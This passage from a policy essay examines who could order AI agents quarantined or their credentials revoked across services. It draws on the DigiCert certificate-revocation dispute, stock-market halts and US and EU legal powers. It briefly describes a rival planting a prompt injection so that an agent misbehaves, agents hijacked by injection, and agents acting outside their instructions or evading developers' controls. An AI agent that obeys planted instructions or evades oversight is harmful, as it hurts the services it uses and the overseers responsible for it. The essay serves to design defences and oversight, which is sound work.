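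Alegeus, a DigiCert customer that runs a payment platform for health benefits, had 72 affected certificates. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) reports that it had to coordinate the replacements with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. Alegeus asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can impose before hearing the other side, and the judge granted it about an hour later. The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

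DigiCert received the order at 19:01, about three and a half hours before the deadline. At 19:52 it decided to allow delays of up to 120 hours, until 3 August. It meant to reserve them for exceptional cases, but about 500 requests arrived and it couldn't sort them in time. It closed applications on 31 July, and the next day it gave all customers who hadn't yet replaced their certificates until 3 August (DigiCert, 2024). It finished revoking all 83,267 certificates on 3 August, the day the court lifted the order at both companies' request.

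### What the court order changed

The order covered fewer than one in a thousand of the certificates, yet DigiCert missed the 24-hour deadline for all of them. The order wasn't the only cause, because DigiCert had been discussing critical infrastructure with browser makers since early that morning and was still free to revoke the other 83,195 certificates. But DigiCert later said that allowing an exception for one customer had led many more to request one. An agent issuer could avoid this by deciding, when it grants credentials, which agents qualify for special treatment.

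According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), an applicant for such an order must show likely irreparable harm, a likelihood of winning the case, a favourable balance of hardship, and a benefit to the public. Alegeus argued that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a week's delay would harm nobody. The judge didn't hear that DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice when industry rules required it. Nobody spoke for the public, who rely on certificates to show that a website is genuine. People harmed by a faulty agent would also be unrepresented at a hearing like this.

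heise's *DigiCert* reported that the court considered the revocation a breach of contract. That goes too far, because the judge had to decide only whether Alegeus was likely to win, and the companies settled before any hearing.

Under the decision rule, DigiCert should have delayed revoking Alegeus's certificates. Nobody doubted that Alegeus controlled its websites, so its certificates were almost certainly not fraudulent, and revoking them would do serious harm. But DigiCert couldn't assess 6,807 customers individually in a day. A uniform deadline makes sense when there is no time for individual decisions, even though it will be wrong in some cases.

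The order also created pressure for faster revocation. In the discussion under Rowley's second report, one participant warned that browser makers might make the time limit "near-instant", so that nobody could reach a court first. Another said that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling its customers. Agent revocation would work this way, because an issuer that acts within minutes will finish before any judge can intervene. A court could then only order the issuer to restore the credential, so wrongly suspended users would depend on a quick remedy.

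Certificate authorities have since concentrated on preparation. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires each authority to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. DigiCert stopped recognising exceptional circumstances, set a six-hour target for compiling lists of affected certificates, and added a way for customers' software to check whether a certificate needs early replacement.

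A member of the Chrome team suggested that certificate authorities could avoid some revocations by checking a customer's control of an address with several independent methods, so that a flaw in one would not make the certificate unsafe. Agent issuers could similarly have two independent parties vouch for an agent's scaffold.

### Deliberate abuse

A business could file false complaints to disable a competitor's agents. Online marketplaces already face disputed complaints between sellers. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) reports that a federal court in Utah ordered a seller of baby carriers to withdraw its patent complaints to Amazon about all of another company's baby carriers, and temporarily barred it from sending similar ones. That seller may have believed its complaints were valid, but a dishonest seller could use the same procedure.

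If an issuer suspends any agent after complaints from five unrelated services, a rival could easily get an agent suspended by setting up five services that appear unrelated. If agents sign every request with their own private key, the issuer can make this harder by requiring complaints to include the harmful request and its signature, which the rival can't forge. The rival could still plant a prompt injection on its own website, wait for the agent to misbehave there, and submit a genuine record of the result. Issuers should therefore look for harm at services with no connection to one another, and give less weight to services whose past complaints proved false.

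Someone who steals the issuer's revocation key could shut out real agents, perhaps all 10 million at once, or just a hospital's security agents before an attack on the hospital. The issuer should keep this key separate from the one that signs credentials, which a thief could use to create false agents, and limit what either key can do alone. For example, one revocation key could suspend up to 1,000 agents for an hour, and anything larger or longer would need a second key held by someone else. This would delay a genuine class-wide revocation, so the second keyholder would have to be available at all hours.

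Issuers may also abuse their power. An issuer that sells agents could delay restoring a competitor's agents or threaten customers who want to leave. DigiCert said in the same discussion that certificate authorities had tried to use revocation to keep customers. Chan and colleagues warn that outside interests may capture the bodies that certify agents. An issuer should have to give a specific reason for each revocation, and an agent in good standing should be able to move to another issuer without losing its record.

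Governments could press issuers to disable tools that dissidents use, such as an agent that translates banned news or helps people get around censorship. The privacy methods described earlier wouldn't prevent this. They hide users' names, but a government needs only the tool's system identifier.

Emergency procedures can help a government act before anyone objects. *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (Masella and Gershel, 2024) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded a judge to freeze a cryptocurrency company's assets before the company could respond. An official who wanted to suppress a tool used for dissent could ask for the same kind of one-sided hearing, although that case did not involve dissent.

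### Civil-liberties objections

Chan and colleagues raise several of these objections to their own proposals in a 2025 paper. They warn that linking agents to people could endanger users' safety, discourage whistleblowers and suppress new ideas. The threat of losing anonymity may have these effects even if nobody ever unmasks the user. They conclude that such links may not be appropriate everywhere.

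In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues also warn that services may unfairly refuse some people's agents if issuers add information about users to predict fraud. They compare this to software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English. False alarms could similarly be more common for some groups. If a detector wrongly flags 0.3% of a group's healthy agents each day instead of 0.1%, each agent's chance of a false alarm within a year rises from 31% to 67%.

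The same paper adds that governments could try to enforce rules on particular agents. As people come to depend on personal assistants, this could become a way to control what those people do. Requiring credentials only for high-risk actions such as payments would reduce this danger, because a government could then block an agent's payments but not its ability to read and search.

### Safeguards

A second check before any long suspension is the most useful safeguard, because it protects people before they lose anything. More severe restrictions should require stronger evidence. One alarm might justify slowing an agent down for a few minutes, while permanent removal should require signed evidence and approval by two people who have examined it separately.

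Automatic expiry ends a suspension unless somebody renews it, so nobody stays locked out because an official forgot to lift it. The restraining order against DigiCert had such a limit. But expiry works only if reviewers can keep up. In the first example, the detector flags 10,099 agents. At ten minutes each, 50 reviewers would need about 34 hours to review them all. If suspensions expired after half an hour, nearly all the faulty agents would return without a review. An independent second check would reduce the number of flagged agents to about 108, which the same reviewers could examine in 22 minutes. When reviewers fall behind, agents whose suspensions expire could regain read-only access instead of full access.

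An appeal should cost little and go to someone who had no part in the original decision. Alegeus could get a judge's order in an hour because it had lawyers ready, but most people who run their own agents don't. A principal should also be able to appeal without giving a name, by signing the appeal with the agent's private key. A thief who had copied the key could do the same, so the reviewer would still have to examine the agent's conduct.

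After the DigiCert case, the CA/Browser Forum slides suggested publishing the names of customers who go to court and seeking sanctions against them. DigiCert's lawyers advised that courts wouldn't enforce a contract that barred customers from suing. Issuers of agent credentials shouldn't try to deter legal challenges, since some challengers will have had their agents' credentials revoked by mistake.

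Compensation would make issuers take the cost of mistakes into account. At $20 for each wrongful quarantine, 10,000 false alarms would cost $200,000, or 2 cents for each of the 10 million agents. If that many false alarms occurred every day, the cost would be about $7 per agent a year. If the issuer instead fully revoked every flagged agent and paid $1,000 for each mistake, the cost would be $365 per agent a year. Compensation is therefore affordable if issuers quarantine first. But an issuer that pays only for wrongful stops will hesitate too long over dangerous agents, so it should also pay for some of the harm that results when it ignores good evidence.

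A public log could record the reason for each suspension, how long it lasted, who approved it and whether a reviewer upheld it. Outsiders could then see whether an issuer suspended its competitors' agents unusually often, or whether one government was behind many of the requests. The entries should leave out users' names, and some details may have to stay sealed for a time, as in the escrow ledger.

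The log would also improve later decisions, because an issuer can estimate *p* from the share of similar alarms that proved correct. *Removable Defects* notes that a well-run system prevents catastrophes and so produces few examples for training its detector. Those examples have to come from history, simulations or other agents' failures, and issuers could learn from one another's examples by sharing their logs.

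## Who may order a quarantine across platforms

Reviews, appeals and public logs can limit the power to stop agents, but somebody has to hold that power first. No law in the United States or the European Union yet gives anyone a power designed to make every online service refuse a particular agent. Seven kinds of organisation might order a quarantine, and each can do only part of the job today:

| Who | Power to order a stop now | Speed | What it knows | Conflict of interest | Who can overrule it |
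|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying service | On its own site | Seconds | The agent's requests there | May want to exclude a rival's agent or keep a paying one | Courts |
| Issuer | Over its own credentials | Minutes | Complaints from many services | Earns fees from principals and may sell agents itself | Courts, and services that stop trusting it |
| Model provider | Over models it runs | Seconds to hours | The agent's reasoning and actions | Loses revenue and may have to admit a fault | Courts and regulators |
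| Industry body | None | Depends on its members | What members choose to share | Its members are competitors | Its members and competition authorities |
| National agency | Narrow, and different in each country | Hours to months | What companies report | Political pressure | Courts and ministers |
| Court | Over the parties before it | An hour to months | What the parties tell it | Few, but it may hear only one side | Higher courts |
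| International body | None | Days at best | What governments report | Its members' rival interests | Member states |

### What companies can do without permission

A website can usually refuse an agent under its own terms of service, without asking a court or regulator. Most of its legal duties come afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires sites that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules. Competition and discrimination law also limit refusals, because a site may have mixed motives. Amazon was offering shoppers its own AI assistant when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store.

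The issuer comes closest to having the power to order a quarantine across platforms, because suspending an agent's credential affects every service that checks it. The issuer's authority comes from its contract with the principal or deployer. But no law requires an issuer to act on a well-founded complaint, and one that depends on a large customer's fees may prefer to wait.

A model provider knows the most because it can read what an agent was trying to do and check whether other instances are doing the same. OpenAI had this access in June 2026, but its on-call staff still advised that the test could continue.

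An industry body could pass warnings between companies that don't trust one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already has channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this continuous sharing from reporting, which tells an authority about an incident afterwards, and from response, which contains the incident as it happens. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. The slides also warn against assuming that a duty to report creates the ability to respond.

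If competitors agreed to refuse a particular agent, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange warnings about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law, but expressly doesn't permit boycotts. The proposed Great American AI Act would renew and update that law, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Companies would face less legal risk if the industry body only published a warning and each company decided separately what to do, though some would decide slowly.

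### What US agencies can order

CISA can order an immediate disconnection, but only in federal civilian agencies. In December 2020, after intruders hid malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software, CISA issued an emergency directive on a Sunday night ordering those agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately and report back by noon on Monday. The directive quarantined a whole population of software by product and version in less than a day. CISA only advised the thousands of companies that had installed the same software.

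CISA could probably use the same power to make federal websites refuse agents built on a faulty model. Banks, shops and forums could ignore the order. The military and the intelligence agencies could too, because the directives don't cover them.

The Treasury's sanctions reach further, because every US company must stop dealing with a sanctioned party. They require a declared national emergency and a foreign party with an interest in some property. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to block the programs that nobody could alter or control, because they weren't property. An agent with a principal is under somebody's control, but officials would have to show that the principal was foreign, and they couldn't learn that from a pseudonymous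 credential.

Agencies can't order a stop during an incident they haven't heard about. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) give federal civilian agencies one hour to report an incident, while reporting is voluntary for everyone else. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours (NASCUS, *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*). *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described the rule in late September as still pending, with key details uncertain. At Hugging Face, less than 58 hours passed between the first leak and the last recorded action, so a report sent at the 72-hour limit would have arrived after the attack ended.

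### Voluntary practices and preapproved containment

In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the US government's current term for AI in its title. It is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to deployers. It advises them to:

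- write a policy that sets out the response to each of several defined scenarios, and automate its enforcement
- build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly
- agree on severity scores before an incident, and run drills
- open a channel through which outsiders can report trouble

A channel of that kind could have helped Hugging Face in July. Other practices cover shutting down undesired activity, checking containment before agents resume work, and notifying affected parties and the government. The practices are all voluntary. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them, but neither it nor its partners can punish a company that doesn't.

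The definition of an incident also leaves out hijackings by prompt injection. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and the agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction. If an attacker hijacks the recommendation agent this way, the scheme treats it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, even though the forum being spammed would need the same quarantine.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies' guidance calls for "shut down policies" and for executives to be more personally involved in pausing or restarting a project once they know the risks. Their involvement is sensible for a restart, when there is time to think, but for an urgent pause outside working hours, executives would do better to approve the conditions in advance and let somebody else apply them.

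CISA published the alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) on 30 November, after responding to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents against federal, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The alert urges organisations to name the people who may carry out containment during an incident, and to approve and test the steps beforehand. A service could follow this advice today by giving its night-shift engineer written permission to suspend any agent's payment access for an hour.

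Without such permission, staff tend to pass the decision up to their superiors. A practitioner quoted by Security Magazine describes staff repeatedly escalating requests to shut down a network until they reach a chief executive or commissioner, while "valuable time is being lost". The same practitioner wants plans to specify what protection the person making the decision will have. Such protection matters for quarantining agents too, since an engineer who expects blame for a false alarm but not for a delay will usually wait.

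Roles across companies are still unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

### The EU's corrective powers

European authorities have stronger powers on paper. Most of the AI Act's enforcement provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many duties on high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but the two powers relevant here don't depend on those duties.

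Article 79 concerns AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. A national authority evaluates the system.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days.
3. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority can itself restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.
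4. It informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the others must take similar steps.

The operator normally gets at least 10 working days to comment before a measure takes effect, though an authority can skip this period in an emergency. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that is in use. An authority might therefore be able to order a deployer to have its agents' credentials suspended, but nobody appears to have tested this.

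Article 93 covers general-purpose models, including those behind most agents. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

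Both powers suit dangerous products that stay on sale for weeks, but they are far too slow for an agent that does its damage within hours. They also apply to those who supply or operate AI, so neither lets an authority tell a forum to refuse an agent. Another option may be the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which lets national authorities give essential companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. NIS2 covers some firms that issue electronic certificates, and an issuer of agent credentials might be covered if it registered as such a firm.

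### Courts and international bodies

Courts have the broadest powers and can act quickly, as the DigiCert restraining order showed, but their orders reach few people. Under US federal rules, an injunction binds the parties, those who work for them, and others who knowingly act in concert with them, so a ruling against one agent's deployer can't bind thousands of unrelated websites. A temporary order made without hearing the other side also lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

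The Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers, received instructions through 277 .com addresses. In February 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal court to order VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to cut them off. The order bound only VeriSign, but the addresses stopped working for everybody. An agent's issuer is in a similar position, so a court that wanted a quarantine would direct its order to the issuer.

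No international body can order a quarantine. In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russia's internet domains and help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it couldn't take sides. An international body with power over agent credentials would receive similar requests in wartime.

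### The draft Anthropic bill

The main US dispute is over how much danger the government must show, and to whom, before it stops a model. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers.

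The draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits a fourth category from Anthropic's June framework, AI that speeds up AI development.

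Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. A judge in Washington would make the final decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

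Safety advocates reacted angrily to the bill, which they thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argues that blocking a model's release might become legally harder than it is today if courts read the new test as replacing the government's broader existing powers. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one.

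Anthropic defended the draft, saying it consisted of sensible policies the company had advocated since June. It has also promised to rewrite part of the bill, which would override some state AI laws. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that three senior senators were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

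A strict test before a judge is defensible for an indefinite ban on a model that millions of people use, but it would be poorly suited to a quarantine that lasts an hour. Most of the incidents that credentials could contain would cause far less than $1 billion in damage, and evaluators who examine a lab periodically are unlikely to be watching when one begins. Neither side in the dispute has proposed a lower standard for short, reversible stops. The bill concerns models, so an issuer could still suspend an agent under its contract.

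### How stock markets stop a runaway program

Financial markets have decades of experience with fast software, and they divide the power to stop it among several parties.

*Exchanges* apply preset triggers. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% causes a second pause, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at a moving limit for 15 seconds. For large stocks, that limit is usually 5% above or below the recent average price.

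*Brokers* must control their own systems. US brokers with direct access to an exchange must run automatic checks on every order before sending it. EU rules require trading firms to have a kill function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. An agent ID would record roughly the same information.

*The regulator* handles longer stops, and those that affect more people need higher approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in one security for up to 10 business days without going to court. It can also close a whole exchange for up to 90 days, but only if the President doesn't disapprove.

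The loss at Knight Capital shows why brokers need their own switch. On 1 August 2012, the firm updated its trading software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the change reactivated an old program that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

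An SEC investigation found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Once trading began, the staff couldn't find the source. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those as well. The preset halts were little help because they stop trading in a stock whose price moves too far, and Knight's orders were spread over 154 stocks, so somebody needed to stop Knight itself. Likewise, a forum that limits all new posts during a flood of spam slows down every user, while the agent carries on at another platform.

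Even Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion in the draft bill.

Preset trading halts have also misfired. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders couldn't value funds that held paused stocks, which made the disorder worse. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within the week, after it had closed the market early twice. Many analysts thought that traders had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in. A published trigger for suspending agents would invite similar behaviour, because an attacker who knew that five complaints cause a suspension would try to stop at four.

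### How browser makers govern issuers

The web offers a model for making issuers act without a statute. If Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla drop a certificate authority from their lists of trusted authorities, visitors to its customers' websites see a warning, and the authority loses almost all its business. Browser makers use this threat to enforce deadlines for revocation, audits and public incident reports.

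Browser makers can act within days. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar soon after the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month. But Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the Dutch government's request, because public bodies needed time to replace their certificates. When an authority has many more customers, browser makers usually give months of notice.

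Browser makers vote on rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but they can also impose rules that the forum has rejected. In 2019, certificate authorities voted down a proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes. Apple imposed a 398-day limit in its own products the next year, and the rest of the industry had to follow.

Few people can overrule browser makers. The clearest legal check on them is in EU law, which since 2024 has required browsers to recognise certificates from authorities that member states have approved. A browser maker with a substantiated security concern may still take immediate precautions against particular certificates, but it must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor. The supervisor investigates and can ask it to stop. Agent quarantine could use the same sequence of immediate action, prompt notice and outside review.

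For agents, the closest equivalent to browser makers would be the largest relying services, such as cloud companies, payment networks and online marketplaces. They could publish a list of issuers they accept and require each one to answer complaints around the clock and suspend agents within a set time. Smaller services would probably copy the list. This would give issuers a strong reason to act, and it would not have to wait for legislation.

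The obvious danger is that a company judging issuers will favor its own business. Google makes the most popular browser and also runs a certificate authority, and a cloud company that judged issuers of agent credentials might well sell agents. Websites also had to satisfy only a handful of browser makers, whereas the large services might never agree on one list of issuers.

### Triggers, duty officers and judges

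A quarantine can begin automatically, on the order of a duty officer whose decision somebody reviews later, or with a judge's approval. Suppose an alarm suggests that a group of agents is faulty:

- A preset trigger stops the group within 1 minute, whether or not the alarm is right.
- A duty officer takes 15 minutes and rejects 80% of false alarms.
- A judge takes 3 hours and rejects 95% of false alarms.

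Suppose also that none of them ever lets a faulty group continue, and that a wrongful stop costs the agents' users $120,000. The average cost of each alarm, counting both the harm done before the stop and the wrongful stops, is then:

| Chance that the group is faulty | Harm a faulty group does | Preset trigger | Duty officer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 a minute | $21,000 | $137,400 | $1,620,600 |
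| 10% | $10,000 a minute | $109,000 | $36,600 | $185,400 |
| 10% | $100 a minute | $108,010 | $21,750 | $7,200 |

A preset trigger is best when the evidence is strong and the harm is fast, and a judge is best when the harm is slow. The duty officer is best in the middle case, which is probably the most common in a real emergency. The figures are invented, and they overstate how well a judge would do, because the judge may hear only from the side that wants the quarantine.

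The three work better in sequence. A trigger could impose a quarantine of up to 30 minutes, during which a duty officer would decide whether to extend it to 24 hours. An independent reviewer would have to approve anything longer, and either side could go to court at any point. As with the SEC's powers, quarantining a whole model version would need higher-level approval than quarantining a single agent. The officer would need the legal protection that the practitioner in Security Magazine asks for, at least for decisions made in good faith and within written rules.

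When a quarantine covers only one issuer's agents, the officer who orders it should work for that issuer, which can act under an existing contract. When a fault affects agents from several issuers, the issuers would need a shared duty desk that could send each of them a warning and a recommended quarantine condition, such as a scaffold version. Each issuer would decide for itself, to avoid boycott claims, and the large services would drop issuers that repeatedly ignored good warnings.

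A national agency should have a reserve power to order a reluctant issuer to suspend agents for a day or two, with a court reviewing the order afterwards. No US agency has that power now. The power should apply only to issuers, because an agency that could give the same order to every website could easily use it for censorship.

### When countries disagree

Issuers, services and principals are often in different countries, and a quarantine that is lawful in one may be unlawful in another. Courts have already disagreed about whether a national order can apply worldwide. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere, because the company was selling a product based on a competitor's trade secrets. Later that year, a federal judge in California ruled that Google didn't have to obey the order in the United States.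 Similarly, one country's court could order an issuer to restore an agent while another country's regulator ordered it to keep the agent suspended.

Some disagreements come from different readings of the same evidence. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th and the EU on the 12th. The United States, whose regulator had certified the plane and worked most closely with its maker, waited until the 13th. If other countries had needed the US regulator's approval to ground the planes, the planes would have flown for longer. An AI developer's own government may be similarly slow to act against it, so other countries need to be able to stop the developer's agents within their own territory.

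Other disagreements are political. In 2019, Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a certificate that would have let the government read their encrypted web traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it. After Western certificate authorities stopped serving sanctioned Russian organisations in 2022, Russia set up its own authority, which the main Western browsers don't trust. A global quarantine system that governments used against one another's companies would probably split the same way, and each bloc would ignore the other's revocations, including those issued for real incidents.

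Issuers could reduce these conflicts by limiting most orders to the country that made them. A suspension would carry a country code, and services would apply it only to their business in that country. However, an agent suspended in Germany could still attack German users through a website in Singapore. Issuers could therefore honour any participating country's request worldwide for the first day of an incident, if the request concerned a specific technical harm, such as theft or intrusion, and came with signed evidence. After that, each country would decide for itself whether to continue the suspension. Governments with very different ideas of what counts as harm are unlikely to agree even to this, so the first members would probably be countries that already cooperate on cybercrime.
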